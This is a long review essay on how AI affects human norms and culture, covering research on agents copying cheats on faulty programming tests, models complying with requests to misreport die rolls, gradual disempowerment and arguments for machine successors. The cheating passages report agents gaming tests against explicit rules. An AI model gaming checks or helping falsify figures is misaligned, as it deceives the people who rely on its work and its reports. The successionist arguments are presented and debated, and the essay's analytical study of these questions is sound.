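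That figure is a reason to watch groups that mix people and agents. If a company added 100 agents with the same fixed habit to a forum of 300 people, the agents would make up 25% of the members. Activists would struggle to keep 100 people that consistent. But the experiment tested whether a group says Q or M, which nobody cares about. People care about norms of honesty or religion and punish those who break them, whereas the agents only lost points. The experiment also used old models and no human participants, so it gives little reason to think that agents could overturn a norm people care about.

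Agents with fixed habits can also support good norms. Han and colleagues describe one experiment in which a few randomly behaving bots helped people coordinate, and another in which players who always cooperated kept the more selfish people cooperating.

### Cheating spreads among AI agents

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models to see whether the agents copy each other's cheating. The agents got programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

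When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats in the record cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But once a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

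An accepted cheat might spread because it signals permission, as it would among people, or because it shows agents a method that works. There is evidence for both. When agents working alone were told only that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents with an empty record and no such message. But many agents copied cheats that were labeled as rejected, which suggests they were partly picking up a technique. Honest work always failed the test, so the incentive to cheat was unusually strong.

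The cheating didn't last long. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents also cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Of the fresh agents that took over with the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

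A person who learns that everybody pads their expenses may take that lesson to her next job. These agents mostly started afresh, so both good and bad norms may disappear more easily from agents than from people. The records agents leave behind could matter more. If the housing court's AI system accepted sloppy filings, the lawyers' agents might copy them, and lawyers who read the same files would learn that the court accepts sloppy work. Vaid tested only agents, and only on programming, so this is a guess.

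### Do people cheat more through a machine?

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls for money. Participants earned one cent per point, so honest reporting paid about 35 cents and always reporting a six paid 60. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it.

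| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By giving the machine a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People cheated more when they didn't have to spell out the lie. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make it easier for people to keep seeing themselves as honest. The results were nearly the same in a second study of people who had chosen to use the machine.

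About a quarter of people who wrote instructions in plain language asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that they asked machines for more of it than they asked other people. Many human agents refused to cheat fully even though they were paid to follow instructions, whereas GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

Institutions depend on people who refuse improper orders. Suppose an order to falsify some figures has to pass through three employees, and each independently has a one in three chance of refusing. The order gets through 30% of the time. If three AI systems replace them and each complies 98% of the time, the order gets through 94% of the time, or 98% if the systems are copies that all react the same way.

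The stakes in the die-roll studies were tiny, and newer models may refuse more often. The studies also don't show that people who delegate become less honest when they act for themselves. They suggest that making people state exactly what they want the machine to do is a fairly simple protection.

### Does AI destroy institutions?

Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that AI weakens expertise by replacing employees who would have passed their know-how to their successors. It also hides rules inside software, where people can't dispute them. A patient whose insurer uses an AI filter may learn that her costs have gone up but not whether there was a good reason. People who spend their time with machines that agree with them get less practice at handling disagreements with colleagues.

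They add that AI can't take intellectual risks or challenge its superiors. Their example of someone who did is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who refused to pass on a false warning of American missiles. The claim about intellectual risks now looks wrong, since AI has found original proofs of famous conjectures. The claim about challenging superiors is too strong, because Claude Opus 5.5 reported a faulty test every time. But such a report helps only if somebody with authority reads it, and the models in the die-roll study did nearly everything they were told.

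In a reply whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Perlman says he thinks Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with ideal courts and universities. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may have to choose between imperfect AI help and no help. That is a good reason to offer her the AI, but it doesn't solve the training problem, because the same tools could leave fewer experienced lawyers in twenty years.

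Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, points out that Perlman runs an institution that has enthusiastically adopted AI and that he drafted the reply with Claude's help. But Horwitz also doubts that AI started the decline, because trust in institutions had been falling for years and their leaders had already become unwilling to defend their rules. He calls AI "an accelerant". If he is right, keeping AI out of a court or newspaper wouldn't be enough to save it. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the original paper but thinks its criticism applies to current systems, not to every possible kind of AI.

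Hartzog and Silbey argue mainly from sociological theory and individual examples, which can show how AI might damage an institution but can't support a firm prediction that it will destroy one. A better test would be to compare courts or schools that adopted AI at different times and check whether their junior staff could still do the work without it.

AI can also help people reach agreement, which institutions need. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), an AI system wrote statements for small groups of British people who disagreed about political questions, then revised them after group members criticized the drafts. Members preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The human mediators weren't professionals, so the comparison was fairly easy for the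 AI. Members supplied the opinions and chose between the drafts, so the experiment resembles the first stage of the housing court, where AI writes and people decide.

### What young people learn from chatbots

A Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

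Advice may matter more than companionship for the survival of norms. If a girl asks her aunt whether she can skip a cousin's wedding, she learns the rule and that her aunt will be hurt if she breaks it. A chatbot can explain the rule just as well, but it won't be hurt if she skips the wedding.

Most young people still have others to learn from. In the Gallup survey, about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the survey doesn't show whether AI made them lonely or lonely people turned to AI. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) describes an international study that linked young people's wellbeing more strongly to safety at home, money and supportive relationships than to online habits.

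Gallup found that young people who had none of the kinds of friendship its survey covered were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. Many people meet such adults through schools, sports clubs and first jobs. If AI takes over tutoring and entry-level work, some teenagers could lose contact with these adults without anyone having planned it.

Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports on an 11-country survey released by the Christian youth ministry Young Life. More than a third of respondents had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. That could help a teenager with a problem he is ashamed of, but he also misses the chance to find out how the people around him would react, and they may be kinder than he expects.

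Most research on younger children involves simpler machines. Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, studied 117 children aged three to six. A program that asked questions during a story helped the children's understanding about as much as a person did. Vollmer and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, tested something closer to social norms than story comprehension. They had people compare the lengths of lines while a group of small robots gave wrong answers. Adults ignored the robots, but children aged seven to nine often went along with them.

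So young children can treat machines as peers worth copying, at least for a few minutes in a laboratory. Neither study followed children long enough to show what happens when they grow up with chatbots.

### When a company's rules become everyone's norms

AI companies write rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and train the models to follow them. The rules apply to models, but more than a billion people use AI and see every day what a chatbot treats as polite, fair or too risky. Hartzog and Silbey warn that organizations using AI hand moral choices to the AI's developers. People who ask a chatbot for personal advice do something similar.

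Suppose a young woman in Manila asks whether she has to send part of her first salary to her parents. A model trained to put the user's independence first may tell her that it is up to her. A model trained to give more weight to family duties may begin with what her parents need. Both answers are defensible. But if ten million people ask, and a change in the model's training rules alters what 2% of them do, it affects 200,000 families, and their neighbors may start to expect something different of their own children.

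Norms among people usually change slowly, as some people try something new and others complain, copy them or hold out. A company can change the answers of every copy of its model in a day. Users may not notice, because each sees only their own conversations.

Written rules have an advantage over most norms because outsiders can read them and object. A company can also correct a harmful rule much faster than a society can drop a harmful custom. Several companies would leave more room for disagreement than one, provided that their rules really differed.

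AI systems also don't always follow written rules. Köbis and colleagues tried to stop models from cheating with a general reminder about fairness and integrity, based on values that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic claim to hold. The reminder worked less well than a blunt ban on misreporting die rolls, placed right after the user's instructions. Most of the agents in Vaid's experiments broke an explicit rule against cheating once they saw that a teammate had got away with it.

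People don't automatically adopt a chatbot's habits either, as the decline of "delve" suggests. Nobody has yet measured how much these rules change what people expect of each other. When a company announces a change to its rules, researchers could ask users of that model and users of other models what they think a daughter owes her parents, then ask again after the change.

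## Would a culture made mainly by machines still serve people?

Culture has served people reasonably well partly because it couldn't survive without them. A recipe that killed every cook who tried it would have nobody left to pass it on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could end this dependence, and that culture might then drift away from what is good for people. The mechanism is plausible, but its worst outcomes require AI systems to keep culture going largely by themselves, and evidence from 2026 suggests they don't do this yet.

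### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues make similar arguments about the economy and the state. Their argument about culture has five steps:

1. Ideas, practices and values have always needed human hosts, because only people could create them, understand them and pass them on.
2. Variants that ruined their hosts tended to disappear along with the communities that held them, which limited how much harm a variant could do.
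3. AI can replace people as the makers, carriers and audience of culture.
4. A variant that AI systems carry can keep spreading even if it is bad for people.
5. The limit on harm therefore weakens, even if no AI system seeks power.

*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026) gives an example of the old limit. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, had a vision that the dead would rise and drive out the British if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle. A year later about 40,000 people had starved to death, and the prophecy lost its believers.

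Kulveit compares this to a virus that kills people too quickly to spread well. A virus that lives mainly in another species and only occasionally infects people can spread well even if it kills them quickly. If AI systems became the main hosts of culture, people would be like the occasional victims.

A practice that harms people could still spread if most of its carriers were AI systems. Suppose it gains 30% more carriers each year but harms people so much that it loses half its human carriers. If only people carry it, it shrinks by 20% a year. If 90% of its carriers are AI systems, which it doesn't harm, it loses only 5% of its carriers and grows by 25%. People still drop out at the same rate, so the practice can keep harming them only if it keeps recruiting new ones.

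For this reason, Kulveit worries more about ideas that persuade people to put their money and effort into spreading them through AI than about ideas that make people destroy themselves.

### What machines would select, and how fast

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to favor cultural variants that are easy for them to process and pass on. Their main example is Sydney, a moody, defensive and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Even Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model, would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. AI companies now usually adjust their models to prevent this.

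People coaxed the Sydney character out, published the transcripts and later wrote the prompts that brought it back, so it is hard to accept Sahoo's claim that the training loop spread Sydney and humans did not. Llama may also have learned to play an unstable chatbot partly from older fiction about unstable computers. Sydney is good evidence that models can store and reproduce a character nobody designed, but weak evidence that such a character can spread without human help.

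*AI-AI Bias* (2024) gives more direct evidence that AI systems prefer AI-made variants. LLMs had to choose between two descriptions of the same kind of item, such as a product or a research paper, and they mostly favored text by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over text by people. Those models are old, but even a modest preference can add up. Suppose 10% of product descriptions are AI-written, and an AI shopping agent comparing an AI-written description with a human-written one picks the AI-written one 60% of the time. If sellers copy whichever descriptions the agent picks, AI-written ones become the majority by the twelfth round. Sellers would then be writing descriptions to suit AI agents, even if the products got no worse.

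The other change is the speed at which new forms of manipulation appear. People have slowly become warier of spam, online radicalization and addictive games, and Kulveit and colleagues call this learned resistance "cultural antibodies". Suppose people need five years to learn to recognize a new form. They are defenseless half the time if a new form appears every ten years, and always defenseless if one appears every five. AI could shorten the time between new forms by trying out thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory and keeping the ones that hold people's attention. This would be dangerous even if human tastes still decided what spread.

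People can also learn faster. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, for example, podcast speakers had begun to drop the word "delve". Or people can get help from tools such as spam filters, which protect those who never learned to recognize spam.

### Do AI systems pass culture to each other?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the best place to look for culture that spreads without people. It had more than two million registered agents by February 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found plenty of variation there but very little transmission. The average content of posts stabilized quickly, while individual posts stayed varied. Agents barely adapted to the agents they talked with or to the votes they received. No agent stayed influential for long, and the agents had no shared memory of who or what had mattered.

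*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports contrary evidence. Agents posted more after getting many upvotes, adopted the norms of particular forums and objected when others broke them. Hostile posts early in a thread made later replies more hostile. Perhaps agents adopt a forum's norms without adopting each other's ideas, but the two studies' findings on how much feedback affects agents still seem to conflict.

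Some of Moltbook's most famous ideas probably came from people. One was Crustafarianism, a mock religion about lobsters and shedding one's shell. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined the posting times of the accounts behind six viral phenomena, and treated irregular timing as a sign of human involvement. Three of the six, including Crustafarianism, began with accounts that posted irregularly. Posts hostile to humans had a mixed pattern, but they became about seven times rarer after the site shut down and restarted, when human operators had to log in again and rebuild their setups.

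*Mind Viruses* (2026) describes a Crustafarian post that urged agents to spread the faith on Discord, Slack and their owners' social media. The paper reports several such attempts but concludes that probably none spread from agent to agent.

Most of these data come from early 2026, and agents have become much more capable since. But in Vaid's later experiments, too, cheating spread quickly among AI teammates and then mostly disappeared. AI systems already make culture and select among variants, but there is little sign so far that they can keep a variant going for long without people.

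### How strong was the old limit?

The prophecy lost its believers, but the Xhosa survived. A commenter on Kulveit's essay points out that they now number more than nine million. People can drop a harmful idea after seeing what it does, even when AI systems carry it.

The old limit was also weak. Another commenter notes that people in China took toxic elixirs of immortality for centuries, while handwashing became common only recently. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. If culture never protected people very well, they may have less to lose than the argument suggests.

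Kulveit and colleagues agree that the limit was imperfect and claim only that it guarded against the most destructive variants. That claim is reasonable, because a custom that ruins whole communities within a year usually can't last, although one that harms its followers slowly can persist for centuries. AI carriers would therefore matter most for the rare variants that do severe damage quickly.

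A further objection is that the same argument wrongly implies that most of the world's ideas should have evolved to destroy the Xhosa, since those ideas don't need Xhosa hosts. This is a good reply to the claim that machine culture would evolve to harm people, because people could lose the protection of being needed as hosts without becoming targets. But a culture that merely didn't serve people's needs could still use up land and energy that they depend on.

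### People still choose what to read and watch

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that AI may produce nearly all culture but argues that people will still decide what succeeds, as long as they have most of the money. Davidson expects that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who are flourishing, just as people learning to grow yams copy whoever grows the best ones.

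In the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit replies that economists tend to take preferences as given, while culture largely determines what people want. Kulveit gives the example of anonymous social media accounts that have almost no money but can influence what the billionaire Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answers that people will own the AI systems that produce culture. A co-author of Kulveit's responds that people already produce clickbait for profit, and that companies will compete to make more of it.

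Davidson's mechanism should work well when harm is quick, visible and confined to the people who adopt a variant. If a man stops seeing his friends because of an AI companion, his neighbors can see what happened and avoid using one themselves. It works badly when everyone adopts an idea together or the damage comes decades later. Nobody can compare a society that handed its decisions to AI with an otherwise identical one that didn't.

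An abundance of AI-made content could help people choose well. One commenter imagines that groups favoring human interests fund only 1% of this content. If that is enough to make their content as entertaining as the rest, people can choose the content that favors their interests. The commenter also notes that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because nobody who flattered the aristocracy was as witty. If witty writing had been unlimited, the court could have read only flattery. Abundance would give people more of what they like, which isn't always what serves them.

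Social media may be the closest precedent. Platforms already spread ideas whether or not they are good for the people who believe them, and the results have been harmful in places but not catastrophic. A commenter on Kulveit's essay who makes this comparison guesses that the chance of an existential catastrophe from such ideas is about 10%, if people have AI advisers that do what their users intend.

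### Would AI trained on human values resist?

AI systems that share people's values could refuse to spread harmful variants. Vaid's experiments on cheating showed that some models already resist bad examples much better than others.

Davidson expects truthful AI advisers to warn people when their culture is heading somewhere they would regret. If AI is well aligned, meaning it reliably pursues what people want, Davidson thinks all of humanity losing its influence is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

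Kulveit replies that the problem goes away if "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity would want after careful reflection, but not if it means that AI does what its developer wants without behaving terribly. A news app could follow its publisher's instructions perfectly and still leave its readers angrier and worse informed each year. A co-author adds that political leaders regularly choose bad advisers even when good ones are available.

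Davidson also tries to make the best case for the other side, in which customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering AI that tells unwelcome truths and persuade themselves that nothing is missing. Davidson found this more convincing than expected but still unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might extend to other subjects. But it might not extend to culture, where people can rarely check whether a change was for the better. AI systems whose values never changed could prevent drift, but they would risk lock-in.

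### Markets, laws and votes

People can also reject cultural variants through their purchases, votes and regulations. Deezer's decision to keep AI tracks out of its recommendations is a small example.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that these systems influence each other. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape the law and public attitudes to smoking. A government that took charge of AI-made culture to protect its citizens would also gain power over what they believe. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that those who expect one system to rescue another overlook that all of them are coming to rely less on people. Elections also can't easily correct a mistake that most voters share. Kulveit writes, for example, that the Xhosa would have voted to kill their cattle if they had held a vote.

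Cowen's main objection is that the world's AI systems are unlikely to collude against people, since Chinese and American systems have little reason to cooperate. This is a good objection to claims of a conspiracy, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on one, because companies competing for attention could pull culture in a harmful direction without agreeing to.

A better criticism, from Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organize against technologies they fear. Their response depends on how they interpret a technology as well as on its actual effects, much as a false rumor can start a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička therefore expects conflict, reversals and different paths in different countries. This is a strong reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable,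 but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

### Flourishing without steering

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, culture made for people thrives but becomes a small, uninfluential part of all culture. In absolute disempowerment, people no longer benefit from culture and may not understand it, or competing AI networks use them as a resource in conflicts over ideas that they can't follow. Relative disempowerment would keep human culture going as *practice*, and perhaps as *improvement*, but not as *steering*. Kulveit and colleagues say this outcome isn't obviously bad in itself, though it would leave people less able to stop something worse.

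Relative disempowerment has been compared to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work, share cultural knowledge more widely and build stronger ties between tribes. Yet these cultures remain marginal in states that other people largely control.

The comparison shows that a culture can be lively and still have little power, but it fits less well in other ways. Indigenous peoples lost control through conquest and forced assimilation, whereas most people would adopt machine culture because they liked it. The comparison may also be too optimistic, because the states that now surround Indigenous communities are made up of human beings, who also need clean water and safe food. A culture that existed mainly for machines might not share even those needs.

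Indigenous communities face this problem directly. Sahoo points out that many of their traditions are passed on through speech, ceremony and attachment to a place, which rarely enter training data. AI can make these traditions less visible and harder to earn a living from even if nobody suppresses them.

### A loss that nobody notices?

Sahoo calls the whole process "memetic capture", in which AI gradually takes over how communities make, choose, pass on and argue about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can no longer tell.

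Sahoo describes three kinds of displacement. In a town's music, for example, AI could displace people from production by writing the songs, from selection by deciding which songs people hear, and from participation when a teenager discusses a song's meaning with a chatbot instead of with friends. Sahoo considers displacement from participation the most profound, because people form and test their values by talking to each other. Displacement from selection has probably gone furthest so far.

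Sahoo's boldest claim is that the loss goes unnoticed because it changes what people want, whereas people notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering. Sahoo's earlier paper, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), calls this "cultural myopia". Kulveit similarly expects disempowerment to "feel fine". In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit predicts that ideologies will present the replacement of humanity as heroic or inevitable, because such beliefs relieve people who find the risks of AI painful to think about.

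As Sahoo defines it, memetic capture is nearly impossible to disprove, because complaints about AI culture would mean that capture hasn't happened yet, and contentment might be a symptom of it. The Indigenous example also counts against the idea that cultural loss usually goes unnoticed. Many Indigenous people know what their communities lost and campaign to get it back. Their elders, stories and languages gave them a point of comparison that people raised entirely on machine culture might lack.

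Researchers can test the claim by measuring the drift separately from people's awareness of it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) shows how to measure drift in what people write. The researchers had Google's Gemma model improve human-written posts on controversial topics, then compared the opinions in the two versions. The model shifted the average opinion on every topic, toward opposition on atheism and toward support on all the others. Models tested in the study spoke favorably of atheism when asked directly, yet tended to make posts about it more negative, so asking them for their views would have wrongly predicted the direction of the shift. In a follow-up study, researchers could ask the writers whether they had noticed any change.

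*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for harm to individuals in real conversations with AI. It counts people as disempowered if they come to hold distorted beliefs, make value judgments that aren't their own or act against their values. Following a chatbot's advice doesn't count by itself. The definition would include someone whom a chatbot persuades to cut off a sister she loves. But because it compares people's actions with the values they have now, it is poorly suited to detecting a slow change in how much a whole generation cares about its siblings.

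Researchers could get around this by recording what people value, and which changes they would regret, before they start using AI heavily. Years later, a randomly chosen group of these people could spend several months without AI. If heavy AI use keeps people from noticing what they have lost, those who take the break should become more worried about how they have changed than those who don't. If both groups are equally content, that would be evidence against Sahoo's claim, though a few months may be too short to undo years of influence.

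Sahoo's proposed index combines the human share of cultural production, selection and social contact with a score for the diversity of AI-made culture. On Deezer's figures, music production would score at least 0.97 out of 1 because AI tracks get at most 3% of plays, but selection could score close to zero. The index could measure how much AI had displaced people, but two societies with the same score might differ greatly in how well their culture served them.

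No measurement can settle which changes count as a loss. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures, yet few people who hold it now want to give it up. They think researchers can still study how different cultures affect people's welfare, even though culture shapes what people want. Sahoo accepts that a community might understand the risks and still choose more AI, and sees no clean way to respect that choice while protecting people's ability to reverse it.

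## If machines carried culture on without people, would human culture have survived?

If no people were left to practice, improve or steer human culture, it could survive only in the sense of *descent*. Some philosophers and AI researchers think descent is enough, or even that machine heirs would be better than human ones. Others think the world would have lost something irreplaceable, however much of our art and science the machines kept.

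### Machines as descendants

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec popularized the idea of machine heirs in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes a passage in which he calls future machines "ourselves in more potent form". On this view, shared genes matter little. Parents pass on a language and a sense of humor as well as eye color, and a machine could inherit the language and perhaps the humor.

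The economist Robin Hanson uses an even broader idea of descent. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a novel counts as its author's descendant, and so do later novels that it influences. Hanson thinks descendants deserve more support if they inherit more from us, need our help, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. Hanson argues that advanced AI would do well on this test because AI systems are already inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they can. But machines that replaced people would harm our other descendants, so machines that live alongside us would do better on the test.

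Machines might soon develop values that we would find alien. Human descendants would too, just as a medieval villager would find the values of a modern city alien. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson says we should accept about as much change in machines' values as we would have accepted in our human descendants', even if the machines change much faster. In his 2023 Quillette article, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he calls for freeing artificial descendants to choose what they become.

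This is a good reply to anyone who wants culture to stay as it is, but a weaker one to someone who cares how it changes. When values shift over ten generations, each generation grows up with the previous one and can argue with it. If machines made the same shift in a year, hardly anyone who held the old values would help form the new ones.

### Is human culture already drifting?

Hanson also doubts that culture is safe under human control. One person can try out a new song or tool, but can't easily change norms about marriage or status. Hanson therefore thinks such norms improve mainly through selection between cultures, as cultures with worse norms shrink or copy their neighbors. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a 2024 talk, compares this to selection between species.

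There are now fewer distinct cultures, famine and war destroy fewer of them, and norms within each change faster. Hanson concludes that norms are probably drifting away from those that help societies survive, and sees falling fertility as a symptom. A shrinking population would eventually stop innovation. The total progress made before then would equal what past rates would produce in a little over 50 years.

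If Hanson is right, keeping machines out wouldn't keep human culture healthy. But fertility could also be falling because selection favors ideas that take up the time and money people would otherwise spend on children. Biologists wouldn't call that drift, which they define as change without selection. And innovation depends less on the number of people now that AI makes discoveries of its own.

Digital minds that inherited our norms could also inherit cultural drift. Hanson expects competition to correct it, because people could copy digital minds so cheaply that wages would fall to subsistence, and poverty and war would again eliminate groups with bad norms. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* warns that people could prevent this correction by loving AI so much that they shield it from capitalism, or by fearing it so much that they tie it to human culture.

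"Adaptive" only means good at surviving and spreading. Minds living at subsistence might drop music and friendship because neither helps them survive or spread. Competition that corrected the drift more fully might therefore leave these heirs with less of what they inherited from us.

### The case for replacement

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues for the more radical conclusion that humanity should eventually let itself die out to make room for artificial beings with better lives.

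Shiller starts from the widely accepted principle that we shouldn't do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice affects who will be born. For example, it would be wrong to keep heating the planet even if the people who suffer would otherwise never have existed. Shiller finds no good reason to accept this but deny that we should greatly benefit future generations when it requires little sacrifice from us. Human lives include aging, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy. Shiller concludes that if we could design conscious beings without these problems, who could live much better lives on the same resources, we should give them the resources.

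Under Shiller's proposal, people would have fewer children, or none, and the last humans would have artificial companions. No one would be killed or forced to take part. Shiller leaves open whether this would be a duty.

One objection is that imperfections give life depth. Shiller replies that designers could include whatever difficulties make a life better, and that we are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery by luck. Another objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller thinks artificial beings could vary far more than we do, and that a small number of people could remain for diversity's sake.

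Even if this argument is right, it doesn't show that human culture would survive. Shiller judges the outcome mainly by the well-being of those who exist, so the argument could hold in full even if our successors had never heard of Bach. A person could consistently believe that replacement would be good and that it would end human culture.

### Do we need a human future?

The argument also requires the harm to living people to be small. Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012) gives a reason to think it would be large, although the lectures don't discuss machines.

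Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In a second scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but people can no longer have children. Scheffler expects that many activities would seem less worthwhile in these scenarios. Cancer researchers would have few patients left to help, artists would lose their future audiences, and people who maintain traditions would have nobody to pass them on to. Even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might be less rewarding.

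We know that everyone now alive will die, yet we carry on cheerfully. Scheffler concludes that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. He admits that this rests on a conjecture about how people would react to knowing that no one would come after them. Some people might just enjoy the time they had left.

Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* uses Scheffler's argument to support making machine heirs. The infertility scenario upsets us even though the people who would never be born are strangers, so Danaher thinks what matters is that someone with similar values continues our projects, whether or not they share our genes. Robots that resist disease might be more reliable heirs than children, though Danaher would accept having both.

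According to Danaher, the philosopher Mark Johnston objects that Scheffler's view makes life a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation needs later ones to give its life meaning. Danaher doubts that the problems of a distant last generation would undo the value of our lives, but sees the objection as another reason to want heirs who last.

Parts of Scheffler's lectures fit Danaher's reading. Scheffler says we want the future to be more like a party we had to leave early and less like a gathering of strangers. A machine society that still told our jokes might seem more familiar to us than a human society that had forgotten them.

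Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that we abhor extinction because we are attached to humanity, rather than because our lives get their meaning from contributing to its future. Machines could use our contributions, but if we are attached to humanity itself, even a better successor can't replace it, just as parents wouldn't trade their daughter for a more talented girl. Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, also stresses existing attachments. Researchers could partly test the two explanations by asking people how they would feel in the infertility scenario with and without machine heirs.

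### Keeping what already exists

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias toward keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Cohen argues that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the first statue as only a container for beauty. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* lists three grounds for the bias: the particular value of the thing itself, its relationship to particular people, and the idea that we should accept some things as given.

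Under Shiller's proposal, everyone now alive would live out a normal life, so it wouldn't destroy any existing person, but it would end nearly every existing human practice. Cohen's view therefore gives more protection to our culture than to the children we might have had.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, criticizes Cohen's principle. We don't need to keep a pleasant sensation when a better one is available, or make a sandcastle last forever. Nebel also imagines that All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's own examples, turns into a Christian rock label. If the label has some value, Cohen's principle gives us a reason to keep it but no reason to restore the college. Once machine culture had replaced ours, the principle would likewise favor keeping machine culture.

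Nebel prefers to limit the bias to things whose lives or existence can go well or badly for them. That clearly covers people, but it covers a language only if something can be good or bad for a language.

Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who want to maximize value can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting an object's history as part of its value. A perfect copy of a medieval cathedral would be worth less than the original because it lacks that history. On this account, human culture's history would add to its value beyond its beauty or usefulness, but a large enough gain could still justify replacing it. Cohen's bias can also be outweighed. It is a good argument against replacing humanity for a small improvement, but Shiller claims the improvement would be huge.

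### Does it matter why people believe in machine heirs?

Kulveit thinks successionism, the belief that AI should replace humanity, spreads by relieving several kinds of distress. AI developers know the arguments that their work could end in catastrophe but want to see themselves as heroes. Other people grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, or want to be on the winning side. AI systems may also spread softer versions of the belief, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious can make its users want to protect it.

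A related idea already has some followers. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) gives a guest's account of a Silicon Valley dinner where the host celebrated being in the last generation that would need to reproduce biologically, because people could upload their minds instead.

Kulveit thinks successionism is false but sets its truth aside when explaining its spread. A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objects that one could explain away fear of AI just as easily, by saying that people enjoy having secret, important knowledge. Kulveit replies that ethics and long-range forecasting are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost anything, and that almost no philosophers endorse these forms of successionism. But Shiller and Danaher defend closely related views.

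Explaining why a belief spreads can make its popularity worthless as evidence. Suppose 60% of AI developers would come to believe in machine heirs whether or not replacement was good, because the belief is equally comforting either way. Their agreement would then be no evidence for or against the belief, and Shiller's premises would be exactly as strong as before. Shiller explains the opposite view in a similar way, arguing that creatures attached to their own existence are biased in favor of their species.

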